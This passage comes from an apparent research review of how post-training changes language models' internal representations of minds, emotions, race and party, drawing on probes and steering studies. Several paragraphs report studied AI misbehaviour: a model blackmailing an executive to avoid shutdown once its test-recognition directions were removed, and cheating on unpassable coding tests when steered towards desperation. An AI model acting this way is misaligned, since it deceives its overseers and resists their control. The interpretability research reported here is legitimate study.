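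Here *norm* adjusts the scale of the activation, *W_U* is the model's own matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each word, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words without requiring labeled texts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" produced "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

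The J-lens and ordinary probes can disagree. A past-tense sentence moved a tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. When the researchers instead told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" rose in the list and the probe hardly moved. They also asked the model either to continue a passage or to say when its events took place. "Past" appeared in the J-lens only when the model was asked about timing, but the model still continued the passage in the correct tense, so it was using information that it hadn't put into a reportable form.

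This adds another possible explanation for the faux pas results. GPT-4 may have represented Lisa's ignorance from the start but been unable to report it until the second question, about which possibility was more likely. Testing this would require access to its activations.

The part of an activation that supports verbal reports is also small. Gurnee and colleagues split the patterns for various concepts into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the small part of another sport's pattern put that sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder scaled to the same size. A probe for envy might mostly follow the larger part, so steering with its direction could have no effect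 even if the model could report the envy.

Whether changing the activations has any effect also depends on the task. When the model processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever the researchers asked. Swapping it for "French" made the model identify the passage as French, and name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish despite the swap. Similarly, a model could use a representation of Priya's envy to predict what she will do next without using it to explain why she left.

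A J-lens comparison of base and post-trained models included nine prompts in which a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top in both models while they wrote their replies, but the post-trained model was more likely to show them while still reading the user's message. A probe trained only on the user's message could therefore make it seem that post-training had created a concept that the base model also had.

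One of the experiments looks like suppression, although it concerns the model's own preferences. Gurnee and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-lens, much more so than in the base model. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option anyway.

If the J-lens finds no trace of a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Dimofte and colleagues used the lens on its own to predict their models' next moves, and it was right only 27% and 33% of the time at the layers they chose, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Trained probes did much better at the same layers. The standard J-lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black".

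In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them.

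### Removing and adding information

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's activations and measures how its behaviour changes. To remove a direction *w*, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

For the original spiteful sentence, *w* · *h* is 15 and *w* · *w* is 9, so (4, 1, 3) becomes about (0.67, −0.67, −0.33). The dutiful sentence's activation becomes about (2.67, −2.67, −1.33). Both now score zero, so the old probe can't distinguish them. But the activations still differ, and a new probe could use that difference. Researchers train another probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

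Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model depended on it. More recently, Gurnee and colleagues used the same approach, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell almost to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text about as well as before.

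Adding a direction can test whether a stronger signal would bring out an answer that the model withholds, but it can also introduce a concept that the model never inferred. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added the direction for "lightning" while it read the prompt. The model reported detecting lightning. Similarly, a model that mentions envy after researchers add a direction for envy may be reporting only what they added.

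Removing a direction can mislead in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 after they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario". They concluded that recognising the test had helped to keep the model from attempting blackmail.

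Nanda points out that the intervention may only have stopped the model from calling the scenario a test in its written reasoning. The share of runs in which it did so fell from 71% to 3%, and what a model writes affects what it does next. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because before the intervention the model hadn't attempted blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test. He also warns that J-lens directions are approximate and that interventions probably magnify their errors.

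Matched stories help with these problems. Researchers can add the same envy direction to both versions of Priya's story. If the model then mentions envy equally often in both, the added direction probably supplied the answer. If it mentions envy much more often in the version where Priya had applied, it must be using a difference between the stories that it already represented, as in Zhu and colleagues' steering experiment. A better test is to swap the envy component of the activation between the two versions, which keeps it within its normal range. Random changes of the same size show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Measuring the probability of the first word that distinguishes the answers, before the model writes anything else, avoids the problem Nanda raises.

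### Combining the observations

The table gives a verdict for each of the main combinations of results. The third and fourth columns refer to the post-trained model.

| Decodable in the base model? | Decodable after post-training? | Affects the output when moved? | Appears in the output? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely or never | Suppression |
| Yes | Yes | No | Rarely or never | Rerouting |
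| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rescaling, if its share of the variance fell |
| Yes | No | No | No | Erasure |
| No | No | No | No | Never learned |

Rerouted information also counts as suppressed in the broad sense, because the model represents it but leaves it out of its output. In the table, "suppression" refers only to information that still influences the output but rarely shows up in it.

Suppose new probes detect envy in unseen kinds of story with 88% accuracy in the base model and 86% in the post-trained model. The base model mentions envy in 30% of its answers when Priya had applied for the job and in 5% when Lena had. The post-trained model mentions it in only 2% and 0.25%, but the odds are still about eight times higher when Priya had applied, as in the base model. If swapping the envy part of the post-trained model's activations between the two versions of the story also swaps the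 2% and 0.25% rates, we would conclude that the model's knowledge of envy is suppressed rather than absent.

If the post-trained model mentions envy in 1% of its answers to both versions, and the swap changes nothing, the result counts as rerouting. This conclusion applies only to this question, since the model might still use the information about envy to predict whether Priya will congratulate Tom the next day. The researchers should also repeat the swap with the whole activation, in case the probe's direction missed the part that affects the model's answers.

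If the post-trained model mentions envy as often as the base model did, and the swap still works, post-training has not suppressed anything. A fall in the share of variance that envy accounts for would then be due to rescaling.

Erasure is harder to establish. Suppose new probes reach 88% in the base model but only 51% in the post-trained one. The researchers would still have to try other layers and tokens, more flexible probes, and probes without a penalty. They would also have to show that a probe can learn who got the promotion from the same stories. If all the probes for envy fail in the base model too, that model most likely never learned to infer envy from stories like these, though it may still infer it from others.

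Some results fit none of the rows. If probes can detect the envy only after post-training, post-training has probably added or strengthened the representation, as it did with the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B. If the model mentions envy but moving the information has no effect, the probe may have found a by-product that the answer doesn't depend on.

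## Does safety training remove the readiness to see minds?

A person can work out where Maxi will look for his chocolate without believing that the sea has intentions, but psychologists disagree about how closely theory of mind and mind attribution are linked in people. *Seeing More Than Human* (Atherton and Cross, 2018) describes anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in non-human things, as an extension of theory of mind. If that also holds for language models, training them not to attribute minds could damage their theory of mind. But *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* (Hortensius, Kent and colleagues, 2021) found little connection. Among 108 people, a general tendency to anthropomorphise had no consistent relationship with activity in the brain regions involved in theory of mind. Among 311 others, it was unrelated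 to understanding of false beliefs. The only link was specific to a situation, in which people who saw more of a mind in the characters of a short animated film were better at predicting what those characters would do.

### Removing a direction associated with refusal

In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested three small post-trained models: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared each model's answers before and after removing a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. They intended the altered version to show how the model would behave without safety training.

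The models rated questions such as "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" from 0 to 10. Most of the questions came from a standard questionnaire on anthropomorphism, which 500 people in the United States had also answered. Removing the direction raised the models' ratings by 2.28 points for chatbots, 2.13 for technology such as cars and televisions, 2.32 for natural things such as mountains, and 1.62 for animals. Their ratings of themselves, on questions such as whether they were conscious or had a soul, rose by 2.07. Ratings of humans rose by only 0.74, a borderline statistically significant change.

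The researchers also gave the models three theory-of-mind tests. MoToMQA has statements about what characters in a story think or want, and Hi-ToM has questions about nested beliefs. In SimpleToM, the model has to predict, for example, whether Sarah will pay for a can of soup when she can't know that there is glass in it. None of the scores changed significantly. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals based on the reported standard errors.

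| Test | Change in accuracy | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.4 points | −5 to +10 |
| Hi-ToM | −4.2 points | −9 to +1 |
| SimpleToM | +0.8 points | −2 to +4 |

These ranges are too wide to show that theory of mind was unaffected. The fall on Hi-ToM had a p-value of 0.063, meaning that a change at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the intervention had no effect. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, the score rose by 2 points instead. In a later study, the same team found a change of only 0.2 points, with a range of −2 to +2, which is much better evidence that removing this direction doesn't change Hi-ToM scores. But Hi-ToM is also the benchmark with the nearly perfect shortcut described earlier, so a steady score may show only that the models can still use the shortcut.

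Part of the contrast could also come from comparing ratings with test scores. If an intervention simply makes a model choose higher numbers, all its ratings go up, but its accuracy on questions with right and wrong answers may not change.

Even so, the results count against the idea that post-training strengthens or weakens a single social ability. One social tendency can change greatly while another stays about the same, so evidence that theory of mind survives post-training doesn't show that mind attribution does, or the reverse. The separation may also depend on how developers train their models. The team later said that all the models they first looked at got worse at theory of mind when claims of consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with newer releases, but they gave no figures.

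### Is it a side effect of safety training?

Kim and colleagues found the refusal direction using harmful requests, almost none of which treated an AI as having a mind. They conclude that lower mind attribution is an unintended effect of training against malicious use. But those requests don't show what the developers had trained the models on.

The developers of at least one model family directly taught their models how to talk about themselves. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases in the training data of OLMo 2 and an older model family, Pythia. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appeared in Pythia's pretraining text. It appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close approximation of OLMo 2's pretraining text, but more than 2,000 times per billion in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning examples. If the developers of Llama and Gemma used similar examples, the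 models' low ratings of themselves and other chatbots may have been intended. The lower ratings of animals are easier to explain as a side effect.

Removing one direction is also not the same as undoing safety training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that refusal involves more than one direction, and distinguishes refusals for safety reasons from refusals because the model lacks an ability. An answer such as "I'm an AI, so I don't have feelings" resembles the second kind.

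### Angles between directions

The study uses the base model only to compare directions inside Llama-3-8B. The researchers didn't have base versions of the Gemma models. They computed three directions. The safety direction separates refusing a harmful request from complying with it, and the mind-attribution direction separates affirming that something has a mind from denying it. The third separates correct from incorrect answers about characters' mental states.

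When two directions are at 90 degrees, moving an activation along one doesn't change its score on the other. If the angle is larger, the move lowers that score. The table gives the angle between the safety direction and each of the other two. The averages come from the team's later study.

| Direction compared with safety | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution, last layer | 97° | 122° |
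| Mind attribution, average over layers | 100° | 110° |
| Theory of mind, last layer | 85° | 77° |
| Theory of mind, average over layers | 86° | 86° |

Moving an activation one unit along the safety direction moves it backwards along the mind-attribution direction by the size of the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.12 units at 97 degrees and 0.53 units at 122 degrees. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the post-trained model represents mind attribution as unsafe, while safety and theory of mind remain almost unrelated.

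The angle alone doesn't show which direction moved. Du and colleagues found that post-training built or rebuilt the refusal direction in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, so the safety direction may have moved more than the representation of minds. A steady angle also doesn't show that the theory-of-mind direction stayed the same, because two directions can both change without changing the angle between them. To find out whether the model still represents what characters believe, the researchers would need to train probes on both versions.

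A useful control replaced mental traits with physical or functional ones, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed, and the angle didn't change significantly. The shift therefore doesn't come merely from talking about robots or animals. But cheetahs are fast, while few people would agree that a television has emotions, so the shift could come partly from how the post-trained model handles doubtful claims of any kind. False claims about physical traits would be a better control.

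### Adding a direction for claims of consciousness

In July 2026 the same team published a follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*. For this second intervention, they used the same three models and added a direction that separates claims of being conscious from denials. The table shows average ratings across the models.

| What the models rated | People | Unchanged models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
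|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Humans | – | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |
| The model itself | – | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |

According to the abstract, these changes leave theory of mind unimpaired. However, adding the consciousness direction lowered Hi-ToM accuracy by 6.8 points from a baseline of 40.5% (p < 0.001). The abstract's claim fits the results of removing the refusal direction better.

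The models also answered 95 questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, which records the attitudes of people in the United States. Both interventions brought the models' answers closer to people's, and adding the consciousness direction had the larger effect overall. On a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), the unchanged models averaged −0.73 on whether there is life after death, compared with +0.61 for people. Removing the refusal direction raised the models' average to −0.07, and adding the consciousness direction raised it to +0.53. The models also reported more control over their lives and more hope and optimism. The improvement was largest for values, but that category had only five questions, four of them about making sacrifices for a loved one.

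The measure of closeness was KL divergence, which heavily penalises confident disagreement. Suppose 75% of people say yes to a question and a model gives yes a probability of 1%. Before the smoothing that the researchers apply, the divergence is about 2.9, and it falls to 0.13 if the model merely becomes undecided, at 50%. A model can therefore appear much more human just by losing confidence. This could explain the effect of removing the refusal direction on the question about life after death, where the models became close to undecided, but it can't explain the effect of the consciousness direction, which moved them to the human side of 50%.

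### Restored or added?

If post-training had hidden a human-like readiness to see minds, removing the obstacle should bring back the human pattern, in which animals get much higher ratings than machines. People rated animals 4.4 points above technology, while the unchanged models rated them 2.2 points above. Removing the refusal direction shrank the models' gap to 1.9 points, and adding the consciousness direction shrank it to 0.7, with almost everything rated about 7, including televisions and the models themselves. Ratings of humans may not have changed because they were already near 7.

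The averages also hide large differences between the models. Before any intervention, Llama-3-8B rated chatbots at 5.65 and technology at 4.84, more than twice the human averages, and rated animals almost the same as people did. It had no shortfall to correct, yet it's the only model in which the team compared the directions before and after post-training. Gemma-2-9B fits the idea of restoration much better. Its ratings were far below people's in all four categories, and removing the refusal direction raised each one closer to the human average without exceeding it, from 2.92 to 4.12 for animals and from 0.01 to 1.25 for technology.

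The results on belief in the supernatural are also consistent with the consciousness direction adding a bias. Adding the direction raised belief in vampires from 0.84 to 2.12 on a scale from 0 (definitely does not exist) to 3 (definitely does). Belief in vampires, witches and werewolves rose more than belief in karma or ghosts. A belief that vampires probably exist is hard to describe as a human belief that safety training had suppressed.

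A separate test suggests that the added bias might be a general tendency to affirm. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) built a consciousness direction from the same set of examples in two other models, then asked them about mental traits and about plainly false non-mental ones, such as holding a passport. In Qwen3.5-9B, adding the direction rather than subtracting it changed answers by 3.5 points for mental traits and 3.4 for the false non-mental ones, on a scale from 0 to 9. Guan concludes that the direction mixes claiming consciousness with affirming any trait. These runs were exploratory and didn't test removing the refusal direction, but a general tendency to affirm could also bring survey answers closer to people's wherever most people say yes.

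Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked more directly for suppression. They trained probes to detect what a model treats as true even when its answer says otherwise. When Qwen3-32B denied knowing about fraud or hacking, their most reliable probe indicated that it did know. On 51 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", the model gave "yes" an average probability of 12%, and the same probe gave 7%. For questions about humans, the figures were 97% and 98%. The probe therefore found no sign that the model's denials about itself hid a contrary belief. Two other kinds of probe gave less consistent results, but they had failed to detect the denied knowledge about fraud and hacking. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that steering may give a model a new belief about itself, whereas others have assumed that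 it stops the model from hiding one. They didn't test beliefs about the minds of animals or natural things.

It is also unclear whether base models have a view of themselves for training to suppress. When Šekrst asked the base version of a small OLMo 2 model direct questions, it wrote about itself as an AI in only 0.8% of its continuations. Most of its first-person statements as an AI came when it continued a story about a chatbot. Kim and colleagues never gave their questionnaire to a base model, so they can't show that the higher ratings match those the models would have given before post-training.

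Mind attribution is also a tendency rather than a piece of knowledge, because no rating of a tree's mind is correct in the way that "the blue cupboard" is the correct answer about Maxi. The closest piece of social knowledge is how much of a mind *people* see in a tree, and neither study by Kim and colleagues asked the models to estimate that.

One of Guan's main experiments suggests that models can keep this kind of knowledge without showing it in their own answers. Answering as themselves, six post-trained models rated their confidence in religious beliefs at 2.1 to 3.4 on average, on a 1-to-7 scale. When prompted to answer as particular survey participants, with no change to their activations, they averaged between 5.1 and 5.5, close to the participants' own 5.4. However, the prompts described each participant's attitudes, which gave away part of the answer. A fairer test for mind attribution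 would be to have base and post-trained models predict how an average person would fill in the questionnaire. If the post-trained models predicted people's ratings as well as the base models did, their own low ratings of animals would reflect a change in how they answer for themselves, not a loss of knowledge about how people see animals.

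## How does post-training shift emotion concepts and the assistant's character?

A model can recognise that a user is grieving and still write a cheerful reply. Post-training could therefore change the emotional tone of a model's answers without changing what it infers about other people's feelings. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it mainly concerns tone.

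### Vectors for 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "spiteful". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym. They recorded the model's activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers as it read the stories. Each emotion's vector was initially the average activation for its stories minus the average for all 171 emotions. To reduce the influence of patterns unrelated to emotion, they then removed the part of each vector that lay along the main directions in which the model's activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues.

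The vectors differ most along an axis that runs from fear and sadness to joy. Positions on this axis correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant an emotion is (valence), and positions on the second axis correlate at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is (arousal). The vectors also activate for emotions that nobody mentions. When a user felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more, the "terrified" vector was more active in later layers if the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than if it was 1,000 mg.

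Steering showed that the vectors affect behaviour. The researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% when steered towards it. In one steered run, the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its writing.

### The shift before a reply

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and post-trained models by using the same vectors as probes in both. They took the readings at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply. In the post-trained model, readings at this token correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The comparison of the two models therefore reflects the reply the model is about to write more than what it has inferred about the user.

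Each reading is the cosine similarity between the activation and an emotion's vector. The table shows the average reading over all the prompts for some of the emotions.

| Emotion | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Loving | 0.028 | 0.033 | +0.006 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
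| Envious | −0.017 | −0.024 | −0.007 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a shift towards less pleasant and less intense emotions. The drop in intensity is clearer than the drop in pleasantness, since serenity and gratitude rose along with gloom.

Across the 171 emotions, the two models' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, such as a question about how the model feels about being retired. Post-training seems to have shifted the readings in much the same way regardless of what the user wrote, since the changes on neutral and challenging prompts correlated at 0.90. The changes were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts.

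A constant shift can change the tone of every reply without changing how the model ranks situations. In this made-up example, post-training raises every reading for brooding by 0.04 and lowers every reading for playful by 0.03.

| Prompt | Brooding, before → after | Playful, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Convert five miles to kilometres | −0.03 → 0.01 | 0.02 → −0.01 |
| You're the wisest AI I've ever met | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.03 → 0.00 |
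| How do you feel about being retired? | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.00 → −0.03 |

Of the three prompts, the question about retirement still has the highest reading for brooding, and the praise still has the highest for playful. But brooding is now higher than playful for all three prompts, whereas playful was higher for two of them before the shift.

The actual shift is less uniform. On the actual question about retirement, for example, post-training also sharply lowered the readings for "self-confident" and "cheerful". The base model said it would accept the decision and had no personal fears about its existence, while the post-trained model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The correlations compare averages over many prompts, so they don't show whether individual prompts kept their order.

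The changes grew larger from the early layers to the mid-late ones. We would expect this if post-training mostly affects how the model plans its reply, because the later layers are closer to the output.

The reading for "spiteful" fell more than any other after post-training, so the post-trained model seems to activate the concept less before a typical reply. If post-training had only taught the model to hide spite, the reading could have stayed the same while the text changed. The drop doesn't show whether the model still recognises spite in other people.

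### Do the vectors keep their meaning?

These results assume that the vectors mean the same thing in the base and post-trained models, as Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge. They took the vectors from the post-trained model and did not measure whether the base model uses different directions. This is a general problem when researchers apply one model's probes to another.

One of their experiments supports the assumption. They had the base and post-trained models choose between pairs of activities, and steered with emotion vectors while the models read some of the options. In the post-trained model, the more strongly an emotion's reading was associated with preferred activities, the more steering with its vector raised preference (a correlation of 0.85). The correlation was 0.87 when the same vectors were used in the base model, so the vectors affect choices in a similar way in both models.

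But a vector can keep its effect while its baseline reading shifts. Suppose post-training adds a fixed pattern to every activation at the colon, perhaps because the model now plans a longer answer. If that pattern overlaps with the "brooding" vector, the brooding reading will rise on every prompt, even if the replies are no more brooding. The 0.90 correlation between the two sets of prompts can't rule this out, since a fixed pattern would also produce a consistent shift.

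Researchers could test this by building a second set of vectors from the base model's activations and checking whether they show the same shift. They could also subtract the average shift from the post-trained model's activations at the colon. If its replies became more playful and less brooding, that would show that the shift affects tone.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from base to post-trained models. The researchers built vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at many points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Vectors from the base model still steered the fully post-trained one. So did the earliest usable vectors, even though their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Successful steering therefore shows that two directions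 have something in common, but they can still differ a great deal.

### Do open models show the same shift?

Most replications on open models examine how the emotions are arranged, and only one comes close to repeating the base comparison. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied Anthropic's method to the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The main axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence, so a model can have this structure without post-training. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, but Hollowell does not count it as replicated because it appeared only in later layers and with the full set of emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations with valence of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two other open models, while the results for arousal depended on which model had written the stories.

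A second study by Hollowell, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. This time he built separate vectors for each model, so he didn't have to assume that vectors keep their meaning through post-training. The pattern of similarities between emotions hardly changed, with agreement above 0.99 at every size. But some of this structure may come from vocabulary alone, and it would be surprising if post-training erased something so basic. A method that only counted words matched emotions between two separate sets of stories about 88% of the time.

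Hollowell then made the comparison closest to Anthropic's, using the post-trained model's vectors to measure emotion concepts in both versions of each model on 500 neutral dialogues. Across the 171 emotions, the changes did not match Claude's, with correlations of −0.24, 0.23 and 0.03 for the small, medium and large models. "Reflective" was among the ten emotions that fell most in the largest model, and "spiteful" rose in the smallest. The changes in the largest model also agreed only weakly with those in the other two.

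So the move towards brooding may be specific to how Anthropic trained Claude, but the studies' methods differ too much to be sure. Hollowell averaged over most of each dialogue, including what the user wrote, and could have missed a change that occurs mainly just before a reply.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, provides better evidence on whether post-trained models still recognise other people's emotions. He wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion through the situation alone, such as a table set for two with an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn. He trained new probes on the base and post-trained versions of three models to identify which of eight emotions each scene conveyed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.954, 0.988 and 0.989 on the base models and 0.933, 0.981 and 0.987 on the post-trained versions. These differences are small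 compared with the uncertainty, so post-training erased little or none of this information.

Keeman's results also suggest that recognising an emotion in text without emotion words involves much of the network. In the smallest post-trained model, removing any one of 12 of the 16 attention layers lowered accuracy on such text by more than 20%. Only one layer had that large an effect when the text contained emotion words. In the largest post-trained model, removing a single layer never lowered accuracy that much on either kind of text, which suggests that other layers could compensate for the missing one.

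### Selecting a character

Post-training might change many emotions at once because it changes which character the model plays. Under the Persona Selection Model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Selecting a calm and thoughtful assistant would then reduce both playfulness and spite, even if no rater had objected to either.

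Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant's character in the activations of three open models. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. The roles varied most along an axis that ran from roles like reviewer and consultant to fantastical characters. The default assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end of this axis but nearer the middle of the other main axes. Nearly the same axes appeared when the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the post-trained version's answers. Post-training therefore seems to have placed the assistant within a space of characters the model had already learned.

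Lu and colleagues computed the direction from the average role to the default assistant in post-trained models and used it to steer base models. When continuing the phrase "My job is to", the steered models wrote more often about being therapists or consultants and less often about a religious purpose. Gemma's steered base model described itself less often as enthusiastic, impatient or stubborn. The vector readings for those three traits also fell in Claude. A single change of character can therefore affect several emotional traits at once. The match between the models is only partial, because Gemma also described itself as anxious less often, while the reading for "anxious" rose in Claude.

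*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training can act on the character as a whole. It fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about people, with no examples of how an assistant should behave, and the assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled.

Suppressing single concepts could explain the shift in Claude just as well. Raters might, for example, dislike spite and excessive enthusiasm but have no opinion about brooding. Brooding could still rise, because Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions from each vector. This makes the 171 vectors add up to zero, so an activation that moves away from some of them has to move towards others. In their full table, the rises add up to about 1.20 and the falls to about 0.98. (They don't cancel exactly because cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths.) Some of the extra brooding could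 therefore be a by-product of less playfulness.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results also suggest that training affects some traits separately. Steering towards "impolite" became less effective after supervised fine-tuning, but steering towards "evil" or "sycophantic" became less effective only after DPO. If post-training selected a complete character in one step, we would expect steering towards all three traits to become less effective at the same stage. Post-training could still select a rough character first and refine it later, which is consistent with the Persona Selection Model.

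Some changes in the assistant don't seem to involve the emotion vectors much. Post-training moved the option to "be free from human oversight and monitoring" from the upper half of the model's ranking of 64 activities to near the bottom. But the reading for "hostile" on this option barely changed, from 0.012 to 0.011, and the reading for "blissful" fell about as much as it did for many harmless activities, so post-training must have changed this preference largely in some other way.

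Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the Claude study, warns that training models not to express emotions may teach them to mask the underlying representations. If post-training selects a character, the concepts should also remain available for other characters. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted from the assistant end of the axis in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions of the models' own nature, and they conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant.

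The idea that post-training selects a character explains more of these results than the idea that it suppresses single concepts, but nobody has shown that character selection caused the shift in Claude. A good test would be to have the base and post-trained models write dialogue for a spiteful villain. If post-training selected a less spiteful assistant, the "spiteful" vector should be about as active in both models during the villain's lines. If it suppressed the concept of spite in general, the vector should be less active in the post-trained model even during those lines.

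## What happens to knowledge about race and party?

Preference training can work directly against what a model learned from text about race and party politics. Two studies of Meta's Llama 3 models conclude that this knowledge survives, but they propose different mechanisms. According to the study of race, the post-trained model often doesn't treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. According to the study of party politics, the model still represents the difference between the parties but no longer uses that difference when it writes.

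### Explicit and implicit bias

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people report when asked about a group, from implicit bias, which indirect tests measure, for example by timing how quickly someone pairs names with good or bad words. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted this kind of test for language models. In one example, a model had to write "black" or "white" after each word in a list, and it wrote "white" after "innocent" and "black" after "criminal". For a language model, "implicit" refers only to the kind of test, not to an unconscious attitude.

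*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used 9,232 prompts in closely matched implicit and explicit versions. An implicit prompt gives the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and asks it to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. The explicit version asks whether the model agrees that one colour word is more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman". Other prompts contrast pleasant with unpleasant words, or innocence with guilt. The table shows how often Llama 3 70B linked "black", or a typically Black name, with the negative word.

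| Test | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit, with an instruction to treat the words purely as colours | – | 93.6% |
| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training reduces explicit bias but increases implicit bias. Part of the increase may occur because the post-trained model answers the question more consistently, which would move its score further from 50%. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, and random answers would score 50% on the implicit test and probably near that on the explicit one.

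The last two rows also make it doubtful that the 91.4% is about race. The model linked "black" with the negative word just as often when told that the words were colours, and "black" has many negative meanings in English unrelated to people. With names, which can only refer to people, the model showed the opposite tendency. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is a sensible standard for judging harm to readers, but a high score doesn't show that the model links Black people with weapons.

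### Race or colour?

To find out how the models represent the two words, the researchers used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B, copying an activation from one prompt into another.

1. The model reads an implicit prompt, and the researchers store its activations at "black" and "white" in every layer.
2. The same model reads a question asking whether "something" refers to race or color, and they record the probability of each answer.
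3. They run the question again, but replace the activation at "something" with one of the stored activations.
4. They calculate how much the replacement changed each probability, average over the layers that the stored activations came from, and subtract the change for "race" from the change for "color".

A positive score means that the activation pushed the answer towards colour, and a negative score means that it pushed the answer towards race.

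| Words in the original prompt | Post-trained, implicit | Post-trained, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
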